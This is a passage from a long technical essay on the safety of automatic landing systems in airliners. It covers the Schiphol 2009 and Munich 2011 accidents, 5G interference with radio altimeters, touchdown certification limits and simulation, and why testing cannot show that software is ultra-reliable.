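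The problem arises when the computers decide which of them to exclude. B reports that C is faulty, and C reports that B is faulty. A has received three matching commands, so it cannot tell which report is true. If A accepts C's report, the system excludes B, which is healthy, and keeps the faulty C. When A and C next disagree, there is no majority, and the automatic landing ends after a single fault.

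Computer scientists call this a *Byzantine fault*. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that three computers exchanging ordinary messages cannot always agree if one of them is faulty, however many rounds they use. Four computers can if each also passes on what it received from the others. Another defence is to build each transmitter as a self-checking pair, which stays silent unless both halves agree on the message.

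The older mechanical designs were less exposed to this problem. The Trident's three motors turned a common output, so a faulty motor could not push one way against B and the other way against C.

### Amsterdam, 2009: two altimeters and one autothrottle

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800, flight 1951, crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The crew was flying a Category I approach on one autopilot and had not planned an automatic landing, but the fault began in equipment that an automatic landing also uses.

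The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The right-hand autopilot, which was flying the aircraft, used the right-hand altimeter. The automatic throttle used the left-hand one and would switch to the other only if the left altimeter reported itself as failed. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) gives this sequence:

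1. The left altimeter shows a height of −8 feet and marks the reading as valid.
2. At 2,000 feet, the crew selects a descent towards the glideslope. The flaps are down and the left altimeter's reading is below 27 feet, so the automatic throttle switches to its landing mode and reduces the engines to idle.
3. The autopilot, using the correct height, goes on following the glideslope. With so little thrust, it has to keep raising the nose, and the aircraft slows.
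4. The speed drops below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet. About 24 seconds later, at 460 feet, the control columns shake to warn of a stall.
5. The first officer pushes the throttles forward, but the captain takes over and the automatic throttle pulls them back. Full power comes nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft has already stalled with about 350 feet left.

The pilots could have prevented the crash by watching the airspeed. Both main displays showed "RETARD", the name of the landing mode. But idle engines looked normal at first because the aircraft had joined the approach from above the glideslope and needed to slow down and descend. The crew was also busy with a late checklist.

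The second altimeter worked correctly throughout, but nothing compared the two before the throttle acted, although their readings were as much as 2,000 feet apart. Detecting the disagreement would have been enough, because the safe response was to leave the thrust unchanged, whichever altimeter was wrong. From 2006, new 737s had software that blocked the landing mode if the altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had another manufacturer's automatic throttle and could not use the software. Tests after the accident found that the newer software did not always prevent the problem.

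The fault was far more common than anyone had realised. Recorded data from the aircraft's previous 1,143 flights contained 148 false heights, or one every 23 flight hours by the Dutch Safety Board's calculation, which assumed three-hour flights. Pilots had reported few of them. Boeing estimated that the whole fleet had 456 false heights without a failure warning in about eight million flight hours in 2008, or one every 17,500 hours. The accident aircraft's rate was about 750 times that, so it may have been unusually bad, but at other airlines, too, recorded errors greatly outnumbered those that pilots reported.

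The certification calculation also left out interactions between the computer, antennas and cables, although it covered the components themselves. The manufacturer of the altimeter computers suggested that the signal might have leaked from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground, perhaps because of ice or corrosion. Investigators never established the cause, and the left altimeter's computer passed its self-test after the crash. The airline's technicians often swapped parts between positions to see whether a fault moved with them, which could leave a suspect part in service on the other side.

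The calculated risk also depended on exposure time. Boeing's figures met the required level when averaged over all flight hours, but a false height could close the throttles only during the approach, so the Dutch Safety Board suggested calculating the risk over that phase instead. Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004 and decided that they were not a safety problem, partly because the pilots had enough warnings to recover. It was in effect relying on the crew as a backup, even though the altimeter already had one.

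### Munich, 2011: three receivers and one beam

On 3 November 2011, Singapore Airlines flight 327, a Boeing 777, landed automatically at Munich and ran off both sides of the runway. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft had approval for landings with a visibility of 100 metres, but visibility was 2,000 metres and the captain had chosen to use the autopilot anyway.

As the 777 approached, a BAe 146, a small four-engined airliner, began its take-off from the same runway. At that point the 777 was 2.1 nautical miles from the near end. The BAe 146 then climbed away towards the localizer antenna, passing through the beam that the 777 was following. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what happened next:

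1. Between about 110 and 30 feet, the 777 receives an irregular localizer signal. The signal then indicates that the aircraft is drifting further and further to the right.
2. The autopilot corrects to the left. The aircraft banks by up to 3.5 degrees and touches down on its left wheels.
3. The autopilot changes to rollout mode and uses the rudder to follow the false signal towards the edge of the runway.
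4. The captain applies right rudder, without effect because the autopilot is still engaged. The aircraft leaves the runway at 123 knots.
5. Both pilots push harder on the pedals and the autopilot disconnects. The aircraft turns back, crosses the runway and stops in the grass on the other side.

The captain also reported pressing the go-around button. It no longer worked, because the system disables go-around mode once a main wheel is on the ground and the calculated height is below 2 feet.

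This 777 had three autopilot computers and three localizer receivers. All the receivers picked up the same disturbed beam, so a vote between them could not have revealed the error. The aircraft also had a monitor for this kind of interference. When the monitor detects a disturbance, the autopilot briefly ignores the beam and holds the aircraft's attitude using inertial sensors, which need no outside signal. This is a more promising defence than a fourth receiver, but the autopilot still followed the false signal on this landing.

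### Protecting the beam

The main defence is to keep traffic out of the *critical* and *sensitive* areas around the antennas and along the runway. Under the German rules then in force, this protection applied when the runway visual range was 600 metres or less, or the cloud base was down to 200 feet. Once an arriving aircraft was within 2 nautical miles of the runway, no other arrival or departure was allowed where it could distort the beam.

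Munich ended its low-visibility procedures about an hour before the incident, when the weather improved, and controllers could again let departures leave closer to arrivals. This made the automatic landing riskier, even though the pilots could see further. The pilots could have asked for low-visibility protection, but AVweb's *Autoland Runway Excursion Blamed On Pilots* reports that the captain did not tell air traffic control about the automatic landing.

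European guidance had already warned that an autopilot following a disturbed beam could make sudden movements close to the ground. When a pilot in Australia announces an automatic landing, controllers reply either that low-visibility procedures are in force or that the critical area is "not protected", according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

The ground station also checks its own signal, using three kinds of monitor:

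- An *integral monitor* samples the signals inside the antenna system.
- A *near-field monitor* has a receiver a short distance in front of the antennas and detects faults in the transmitting equipment. It is optional.
- A *far-field monitor* has a receiver some kilometres away, often near the start of the runway, and can detect reflections from objects around it. Category II and III operations require one.

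If the signal goes outside its limits, the monitoring system shuts the transmitter down or switches to a backup. The aircraft then gets a brief interruption or a lost signal, which it can detect, instead of continued false guidance. Before this happens, international standards allow a Category III localizer to transmit outside its limits for up to two seconds, during which an aircraft at 140 knots covers about 470 feet. EASA therefore requires manufacturers to examine how the aircraft behaves with an error just inside the monitor's threshold, during the delay before an alert, and while the transmitter changes over.

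Monitors cannot replace the protected zones, because a reflection may distort the beam at the landing aircraft while leaving it almost unchanged at a fixed receiver on the ground. Manufacturers use a figure of one undetected false signal in two billion landings for the ground equipment. This figure covers faults in that equipment but not the chance that somebody lets another aircraft through the beam.

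### 5G and the radio altimeter

Radio altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz and rely on very weak reflections. For decades, satellite services were the main users of nearby frequencies, and their signals were too weak to interfere. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to much more powerful mobile networks, including 5G.

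A strong signal in a neighbouring band can swamp the altimeter's reflected signal, and a transmitter's unwanted emissions can spill into the altimeter's band. The altimeter may then show a false height or none at all. In October 2020 the aviation standards body RTCA concluded, in a report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that the industry could not adequately reduce the risk by "acting alone".

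Most airliners have two or three radio altimeters for automatic landing, which guards against a failure in one unit. But their antennas are all on the same aircraft, so a mobile network transmitter can interfere with all of them at nearly the same time. If the interference causes the readings to disappear or disagree, the monitors may disconnect the automatic landing, which is safe only if the crew can go around. If it shifts all the readings in the same direction, comparing them may not reveal the error. The flare could then start early if the readings are too low, or late if they are too high. Other equipment, including the terrain alarms, uses the same heights. In a directive, the FAA (2023) warned that missing or false heights, together with their effects elsewhere in the cockpit, could make it impossible to continue the flight and land safely.

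The first defences kept the signals and the aircraft apart. Verizon, AT&T and 19 other licence holders volunteered to limit their transmissions until 1 January 2028, and the FAA restricted low-visibility landings by aircraft whose altimeters could not tolerate the interference.

FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (July 2026) requires every radio altimeter in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia to meet a minimum standard of resistance to interference. US airlines and larger foreign airliners must comply by 30 December 2030, and other aircraft by 31 October 2034. The first deadline falls one day before new mobile services are allowed to begin in the band up to 4.14 gigahertz, which will reduce the gap between mobile network and altimeter frequencies from 220 megahertz to 60.

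The FAA estimates the total cost of the radio altimeter upgrades at $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion. In October, *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades* (Ryan, 2026) reported that wireless companies would help pay for them. *FAA Proposes New 5G-Related Restrictions for Helicopters in Canada* (Walsh, 2026) described limits the agency proposed the same month on certain approaches, autopilot modes, take-offs and landings by helicopters with vulnerable altimeters in Canadian airspace.

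One commenter on the FAA's draft rule questioned whether it was necessary, because the existing restrictions had kept flights safe and no systematic interference had occurred. That record is good evidence that the restrictions work, but much weaker evidence of how the altimeters would perform without them. The FAA states that the equipment now in service could not withstand mobile signals at the full strength the original 2020 rules allowed. The voluntary limits expire almost three years before the airlines' deadline, so until the new altimeters are in place, the safety of a landing depends partly on how mobile companies run their networks.

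## Showing in simulation, flight test and service that the system lands safely

An automatic landing can go wrong even when every channel is working. If a tailwind carries the aircraft too far along the runway, all the channels may still calculate the same commands. Redundancy doesn't help here, so the manufacturer must also show that a system with no faults almost always lands in the right place.

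### The touchdown limits

EASA gives the acceptable probabilities per landing in two columns, headed "average" and "limit":

| Outcome | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft from the near end of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown more than 2,700 ft from the near end | 1 in a million | not used |
| Touchdown more than 3,000 ft from the near end | not used | 1 in 100,000 |
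| Outer wheels more than 70 ft from the centreline | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Landing load beyond the structural limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller hits the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

The FAA sets the same figures as those in the average column. On a runway 150 feet wide, wheels 70 feet from the centreline are 5 feet from the edge. The structural limit typically corresponds to a descent rate of 10 feet per second at touchdown, and an aircraft that did not flare would touch down at about 12 feet per second.

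For the average column, every condition, including weight, wind and the quality of the radio beam, varies as it would in service. For the limit column, the analyst holds one condition at its worst permitted value while the rest vary. Wind has its own rule, which accounts for how often strong winds occur.

The limit column rules out designs that are safe enough on average but too risky in a particular condition. Suppose one landing in 100 is made with the centre of gravity as far back as the rules allow, and the aircraft lands short in one in 20,000 of those landings. They add only one in two million to the average risk, so the aircraft could still pass on average. But an airline that always loaded its aircraft that way would face the higher risk on every flight. The design fails the limit requirement because one in 20,000 is five times the allowed rate. EASA also lets manufacturers use this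 column to assess a particular airport, where the altitude and runway slope never vary.

The average figures add up to about four landings in a million, so a system that barely met them could satisfy the Air Registration Board's target only if most landings outside the limits were survivable. Many would be, since an aircraft that touches down 2,750 feet along a 9,000-foot runway still has 6,250 feet to stop. A wing strike is more dangerous, which presumably explains its stricter limit.

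### Landing a model millions of times

Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) lists weight, centre of gravity, wind, altitude and runway slope among the many things that affect an automatic landing. Test pilots cannot fly every combination. Airbus flies a very large number of approaches, but completes the assessment in a simulator once flight tests have validated it. The usual technique is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs:

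1. Engineers build a mathematical model of the aircraft, its engines, landing gear and autopilot. The model includes ground effect, the change in lift and drag as the wings approach the runway.
2. For each run, a computer draws a weight, a wind, a pattern of turbulence, a set of beam errors and so on, each from a distribution that reflects how often the values occur.
3. The computer simulates the landing and records where, how hard and at what angle the aircraft touches down.
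4. After many runs, the engineers estimate how often landings fall outside each limit.
5. They repeat the runs with one condition at a time held at its worst value.
6. Test pilots fly the real aircraft, and the engineers compare its behaviour with the model's predictions.

If one landing in a million were long, ten million simulated landings would produce about ten long ones. At a minute each, those runs would take 19 years, so engineers use fast-time simulation, which runs much faster than a real landing. They can also do fewer runs and fit a curve to the most extreme results, but the estimated rate then depends partly on the shape of the curve they choose.

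Simulated landings can't be sped up in the same way when a human pilot flies them. For a new head-up display that guides a manual landing, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, with pilots of varied experience. A thousand landings are far too few to observe a one-in-a-million event. If wind is the main influence on performance with such a display, EASA accepts an alternative test of 80 simulated approaches at the wind limits, with no more than 20% ending in a go-around.

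The simulations must also cover uneven terrain. In one standard case, the ground steps up 20 feet at a sea wall 200 feet before the runway. Until the aircraft passes the wall, its radio altimeter reads 20 feet more than its height above the runway, which could delay the flare.

### What a hundred landings can show

EASA notes that manufacturers have typically flown about 100 landings to validate the simulation. If all 100 are good, the count alone shows only that the rate of bad landings is probably below about 3%. The measured touchdown points provide more information, but not enough to establish a rate of one in a million.

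Suppose the 100 landings touch down an average of 1,500 feet from the near end of the runway, with a standard deviation of 230 feet. If the distances follow a bell curve, the 2,700-foot limit is 5.2 standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is about one in 11 million. However, 100 landings determine the standard deviation only to within about 15%. If the true value is 265 feet, the limit is 4.5 standard deviations away, and the chance rises to about one in 340,000. The same results are therefore consistent with a system that easily meets the requirement and with one that misses it by a factor of three.

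The tests are more useful as a check on the model. Engineers record the wind, weight and beam errors on each flight, enter them into the simulation and compare the two landings moment by moment. The FAA expects them to compare the flight path, speed, rate of descent and touchdown point, among other things. A model that had the ground effect wrong, for instance, would predict the wrong rate of descent in the last few feet of every flight. A hundred landings are plenty to reveal an error like that, but are much less likely to reveal a rare disturbance that nobody included in the model. A disturbance that affects one landing in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 tests.

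The FAA also expects the aircraft to complete at least 95% of about 100 approaches successfully from 500 feet. This tests whether the system is dependable enough to use, and it allows five go-arounds.

Both regulators want test flights at the full wind limits used in the simulation, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. If winds that strong don't occur during testing, they may accept four landings at 80% of the limit, or 12 knots for a 15-knot crosswind limit. EASA also requires evidence that the autopilot has control to spare near the limit. Other test landings include deliberate errors, such as an approach 5 knots too slow or 10 knots too fast.

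Regulators specify how far a manufacturer may extrapolate to high airports. Because the air is thinner, an aircraft lands about 13% faster at 8,000 feet than at sea level.

| Altitude of the flight tests | Highest airport that simulation can then support |
|---|---|
| Sea level | 5,500 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 7,000 ft |
| 5,000 ft | 8,000 ft |
| 9,000 ft | 10,000 ft |
| 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft |

The permitted extrapolation falls from 5,500 feet to zero. In the high-altitude tests, the FAA lets a manufacturer repeat a landing that missed the touchdown limits if data show that the cause was abnormal and unrelated to the system. This is reasonable when, for example, a recording instrument failed. But an unusual landing may also be the only sign that the model omits a condition, and a manufacturer that blames the circumstances too readily could discard that evidence.

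### Why the model can be believed beyond the tests

The long extrapolation from 100 landings to a rate of one in a million is credible mainly because every automatic landing is nearly the same task. *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* (McManus, 1970) describes the Blind Landing Experimental Unit's rule for the flare. From about 50 feet, the autopilot keeps the rate of descent in feet per second to one-fifth of the height in feet.

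At 50 feet this rule gives 10 feet per second, and at 10 feet it gives 2. An aircraft that followed it exactly would never quite land, because the rate of descent would fade to zero along with the height. Adding a small constant solves the problem:

rate of descent = height ÷ 5 + 2.5

The aircraft is now descending at 12.5 feet per second when it begins the flare, almost the same rate as on the glideslope. It touches down about 8 seconds later, descending at 2.5 feet per second.

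With a rule this simple, engineers can work out how each disturbance affects the landing. A 10-knot tailwind adds 17 feet per second to the aircraft's speed over the ground, so during an 8-second flare it moves the touchdown about 140 feet further along the runway. A radio altimeter that reads 2 feet too high delays the flare and makes the descent steeper, so the aircraft touches down about 140 feet earlier, descending at 2.9 feet per second.

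In this example, doubling the tailwind roughly doubles its effect on the touchdown point. When the response is proportional like this, tests in moderate wind help predict the effect of strong wind. The response stops being proportional if a control surface reaches the end of its travel, which is why EASA asks about spare control near the wind limits.

The disturbances are also well understood. Regulators publish standard models of wind and turbulence, which include statistics on the winds reported to landing aircraft. International standards limit the errors in the radio beam.

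A model can still miss differences between individual aircraft, as the VC10 trials showed. Lumsden writes that the trials were going well until the third aircraft, which flared for too long and landed softly but far down the runway. More landings on either of the first two aircraft might never have revealed the problem. The manufacturers reprogrammed the flare computer to tolerate wider aerodynamic differences between aircraft, and it performed satisfactorily in flight tests in the winter of 1968.

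The number of runs needed also led the VC10's manufacturers to change their method. They predicted the system's performance and used test flights to check the predictions, instead of developing the system in the air. In a hangar, they measured how the real aircraft's controls and autopilot responded to test signals. They also improved their models of turbulence and beam noise until the simulation matched the flight recordings. The aircraft was cleared for winds of up to 25 knots, which covered more than 98% of those at Heathrow. In tests it landed successfully in headwinds of 30 knots and crosswinds of 28 knots.

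### From automatic flare to thick fog

Manufacturers and airlines gave the autopilot control of the landing in stages. On the Trident, the pitch and roll channels had separate switches, so a pilot could turn off the roll channel and steer by hand while the autopilot flared. The dates below come mostly from two threads on a pilots' forum, *The first autoland in commercial service?* and *Trident Autoland*.

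| Date | What the Trident did | The pilots' part |
|---|---|---|
| June 1965 | Flared automatically with passengers, in fair weather | Steered by hand |
| May 1967 | Landed fully automatically with passengers | Watched, ready to take over |
| 1968 | Gained approval for automatic landing in Category II | Had to see enough by 100 feet |
| 1972 | Gained approval for Category IIIa, with a visual range of 200 metres | Decision height of 12 feet |
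| 1975 | Gained approval for Category IIIb | Decision height still 12 feet |

The visual range for the last stage was 75 metres, according to 50SkyShades' *Why there was more to the HS Trident*. Progress depended on the airports and the airline as well as the aircraft. Britain had no Category III radio beam until 1968, and British European Airways did not begin full Category II operations until the winter of 1970–71.

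At each stage, the pilots could correct most mistakes the autopilot might make, and the landings provided evidence for the next stage. This worked because fog blocks the pilot's view but hardly affects the radio beam or the altimeter, so a landing on a clear day tests almost the same autopilot performance as a landing in fog. The clear day may even be the harder test, because thick fog usually forms in light winds.

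Clear-weather landings were weaker evidence about the pilots, who had a good view and plenty of time to take over. These landings also gave little evidence of how the crew and air traffic control would manage in fog.

### The Trident's recorded landings

One test Trident, G-ARPB, had made about 1,500 automatic flares by 4 November 1966, according to the thread *Trident Autoland*. That day it landed at Heathrow in Category IIIb conditions, almost nine years before the airline could do so with passengers. According to the same thread, the Caravelle had made 10,000 automatic approaches by early 1967, including 3,500 with an automatic touchdown.

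A sample of 1,500 landings determines the standard deviation to within about 4%, which is much more precise than a sample of 100. If the measured value were again 230 feet, the chance of landing beyond 2,700 feet would probably be no more than about one in four million, provided the bell curve held that far out. But most of the Trident's passengers would fly in aircraft other than those that made the sample landings, and experience with the VC10 had shown that individual aircraft could behave differently.

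Recordings from the airline's own fleet could fill this gap. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) describes using the Plessey-Daval flight data recorder on British European Airways Tridents to help obtain Category III clearance. Hawker Siddeley had obtained Category II clearance by showing the Air Registration Board "a large number of landings" made by test aircraft. It is unclear how many recorded landings the regulator had seen before it approved Category IIIa in 1972.

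Recording touchdown points matters because a count of bad landings would show very little. At the rates regulators now allow, only about 0.2 landings outside the limits would be expected in the 50,000 automatic landings that Tridents had made by 1980. The recorded points show whether the spread matches the model, and whether one aircraft or runway differs from the rest.

Pilots also noticed how consistent the landings were. 50SkyShades quotes a recollection that the Tridents left two black marks on a Heathrow runway by touching down "in exactly the same place". This is good evidence of precision in ordinary conditions, but the safety argument depends on the rare landings that would have touched down somewhere else.

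### The record in service

The Trident, VC10 and Concorde had together made about 55,000 automatic landings in airline service by 1980. British European Airways and its successor had two fatal Trident crashes, one just after take-off at Staines in 1972 and the other in cruising flight near Zagreb in 1976. No airline passengers appear to have died because a certified system automatically landed their aircraft in the wrong place.

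How strongly this supports the Board's target depends on the number of automatic landings, and no authority appears to publish a worldwide count. Airlines now make roughly 35 million flights a year. If one in 100 ended in an automatic landing, there would be 350,000 a year, or 14 million over 40 years at today's level of traffic. Supporting a rate of one fatal accident in ten million landings with 95% confidence would take about 30 million landings without a fatal accident. On these assumptions, the record would include about half the landings needed. If the share were one in 1,000, it would include less than a twentieth of them.

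The total also combines very different systems. A Trident's landings in 1975 are weak evidence about a Boeing 787, and no single type has made close to 30 million automatic landings. Many of the landings were for practice in clear weather. Pilots could intervene in all of them, so the record is evidence about the autopilot and its pilots together. When a pilot disconnects the autopilot at 100 feet and lands safely by hand, the accident statistics do not show what the autopilot would have done.

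Non-fatal incidents can reveal gaps that the fatal accident record does not. When a Singapore Airlines 777 ran off the runway at Munich in 2011, its autopilot was following a beam that another aircraft had distorted. EASA tells manufacturers to base their performance simulations on ground equipment that meets the required standards. A simulation that drew its inputs only from normal beam errors would not have produced the Munich landing, even with more runs.

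## Design faults and the limits of testing

Suppose a programmer types one wrong sign into the calculation that adjusts the flare for a tailwind, and the mistake matters only when the tailwind exceeds 8 knots. Nearly every landing goes well, but an aircraft landing with a 9-knot tailwind flares far too late. Its three autopilot computers run the same program, so all three command the same late flare. Because the three values are identical, taking the middle one doesn't help, and no comparison monitor disconnects anything.

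This is a *design fault*, an error in specification, logic or software that is present in every copy of the design. For such faults, the beta factor (the share of failures that affect every lane) is close to 100%, so a fourth computer of the same design would fail in the same way as the first three.

### Why copies protect against wear but not against mistakes

Redundancy works against physical failure because parts crack, overheat and wear out at different times. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider it reasonable to assume that such failures are independent if the units are well separated. Software faults, by contrast, are present in every copy from the start and have no effect until an input triggers them.

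Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that a program can have a failure probability, even though its answer to any one input is either right or wrong, because the inputs it will receive are uncertain. The program above fails whenever the tailwind exceeds 8 knots, but nobody knows in advance which landings those will be. If one landing in 500 has such a tailwind, the program's probability of failure is 1 in 500 per landing.

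Copies of the same software sometimes fail separately, because they may run a fraction of a second apart or read slightly different sensor values, and some faults appear only in a particular momentary state of the machine. Littlewood and colleagues cite records of fault-tolerant Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software loosely in step and kept working through 82% of the failures caused by software. Running copies this way can help with timing errors, but a wrong sign in a calculation gives the same wrong result in every copy.

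Avoiding software would not help either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that equally complex electronics would be about as hard to check. The VC10's flare computer used analogue circuits, and its designers still had to change it when the third aircraft floated too far along the runway.

### Assurance levels in place of probabilities

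A fault tree needs a probability for each basic cause. An analyst can estimate a radio receiver's probability of failure from failure records, but regulators do not ask for such a probability for a program. Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours does not cover software faults.

The developer gives each program an *assurance level* according to the worst effect an error in it could have, and the level determines how much checking the program needs. The usual standard is DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011.

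| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition must be shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

A typical objective is to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out. To illustrate the last column, suppose a program starts the flare if the height is below 50 feet, the landing mode is on and the altimeter's status signal reads healthy. At level C, one test with all three conditions true is enough, because it runs the statement that starts the flare. Level B needs a second test in which the flare does not start. Level A needs four tests, one with all three conditions true and one for each condition being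 false while the other two are true.

None of these tests would reveal that the program needs a fourth condition, such as agreement between the two altimeters. The automatic throttle in the 2009 Amsterdam crash lacked such a check.

The standard's writers considered setting a numerical target. Littlewood and Strigini quote an earlier version, whose writers concluded that no method then available gave figures trustworthy enough for certification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar wording from DO-178C about methods that predict reliability from a program's structure or its rate of defects.

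An assurance level is therefore a measure of effort, and nobody knows how to convert level A into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators need a very low failure rate, admit that nobody can demonstrate it, and then accept weaker evidence. They also calculate how far a development method's good record can support the next program. If all of the first *n* programs met their reliability target, and there is no other reason to trust or distrust the method, the chance that the next will meet it is:

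(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next program will fall short. Even that estimate is optimistic, because for most methods nobody has established whether the first ten programs met such a target.

### Three divided by the number of trials

A more direct approach is to run the program many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability *p* on each landing, and landings are independent, the chance of *n* landings without a failure is:

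(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* clean landings, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the clean landings alone cannot show that. The table gives the testing needed for three claims, assuming each landing takes a minute in a real-time simulator.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one simulator | Time on 1,000 simulators |
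|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 failure in 1,000 landings | 3,000 landings | 2 days | 3 minutes |
| No more than 1 in 10 million landings | 30 million landings | 57 years | 3 weeks |
| No more than 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |

If one landing fails during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the middle claim needs 47 million landings. Programmers would normally correct the fault instead of accepting it. But a correction can introduce a worse fault, so the cautious course, according to Littlewood and colleagues, is to treat the corrected program as new and start the count again.

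Running the test for three weeks on 1,000 simulators looks practical, and it could find the wrong sign in the flare calculation if the simulated winds included strong enough tailwinds. It would not find a fault triggered by a condition that nobody put in the simulation. The result applies to real landings only if the simulated landings have the same mix of conditions, and small errors in that mix matter when the claim concerns one landing in ten million.

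Engineers have completed tests of this kind for more modest claims. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, which takes about 46,000 failure-free demands to demonstrate at 99% confidence. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

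### Debugging towards one in a billion

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average about once every ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

They then asked whether developers could extrapolate a program's failure rate from the debugging process. A program fails less often as programmers find and remove faults, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the improvement. In one experiment, six stages of debugging cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. A flight-control program reads about ten sets of inputs a second, so it could fail on at most about one set in 360 trillion and still meet the target. The fitted curve implied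 that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to get there, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These times are so long because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. Each remaining fault takes longer to appear, and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from a military command system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

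Littlewood and Strigini put the limits of testing in terms of what a reasonable person should believe. With no prior opinion about a program that has run for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. Anyone who is confident of a million failure-free hours after such a test must have had some other reason to be confident before it began.

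A good development process and experience with similar programs each add a little confidence in a program, but nobody can measure how similar two programs are. For instance, it is unclear how far building an autoland system resembles building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but not several orders of magnitude more.

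According to Littlewood and Strigini, some software this reliable may already exist, but its developers could not know this until it had been in use for a very long time. They advised designing systems that don't need such reliable software. The British nuclear industry, for example, assumed that safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, and also used separate safety mechanisms.

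### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If copies of a program share its faults, one remedy is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification and the programs vote. The Airbus A310 used a simple form of this for its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give the wings extra lift at low speed. Two different programs ran on different processors, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time. This is the fail-passive arrangement of two lanes and a monitor, with some added protection against design faults.

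How much protection multiple program versions add depends on whether they fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that took in simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between programs so that this stage would not remove the same faults from all of them.

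Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that about 20 years of real use would produce a million unusual events.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But they tended to fail together:

| Programs failing on the same case | Cases expected if failures were independent | Cases observed |
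|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at universities 3,000 miles apart made the same subtle mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

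Voting was still worthwhile. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed on only about one case in a million. Reliability also varied a lot, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

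### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and three former students criticized the experiment for several years. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no disciplined method, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. In a UCLA study, by contrast, teams had written six programs in six languages, and of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

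In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults differ. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification had dictated the algorithms and so left less room for diversity than their own. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, also found that failures were not independent (Eckhardt and colleagues, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

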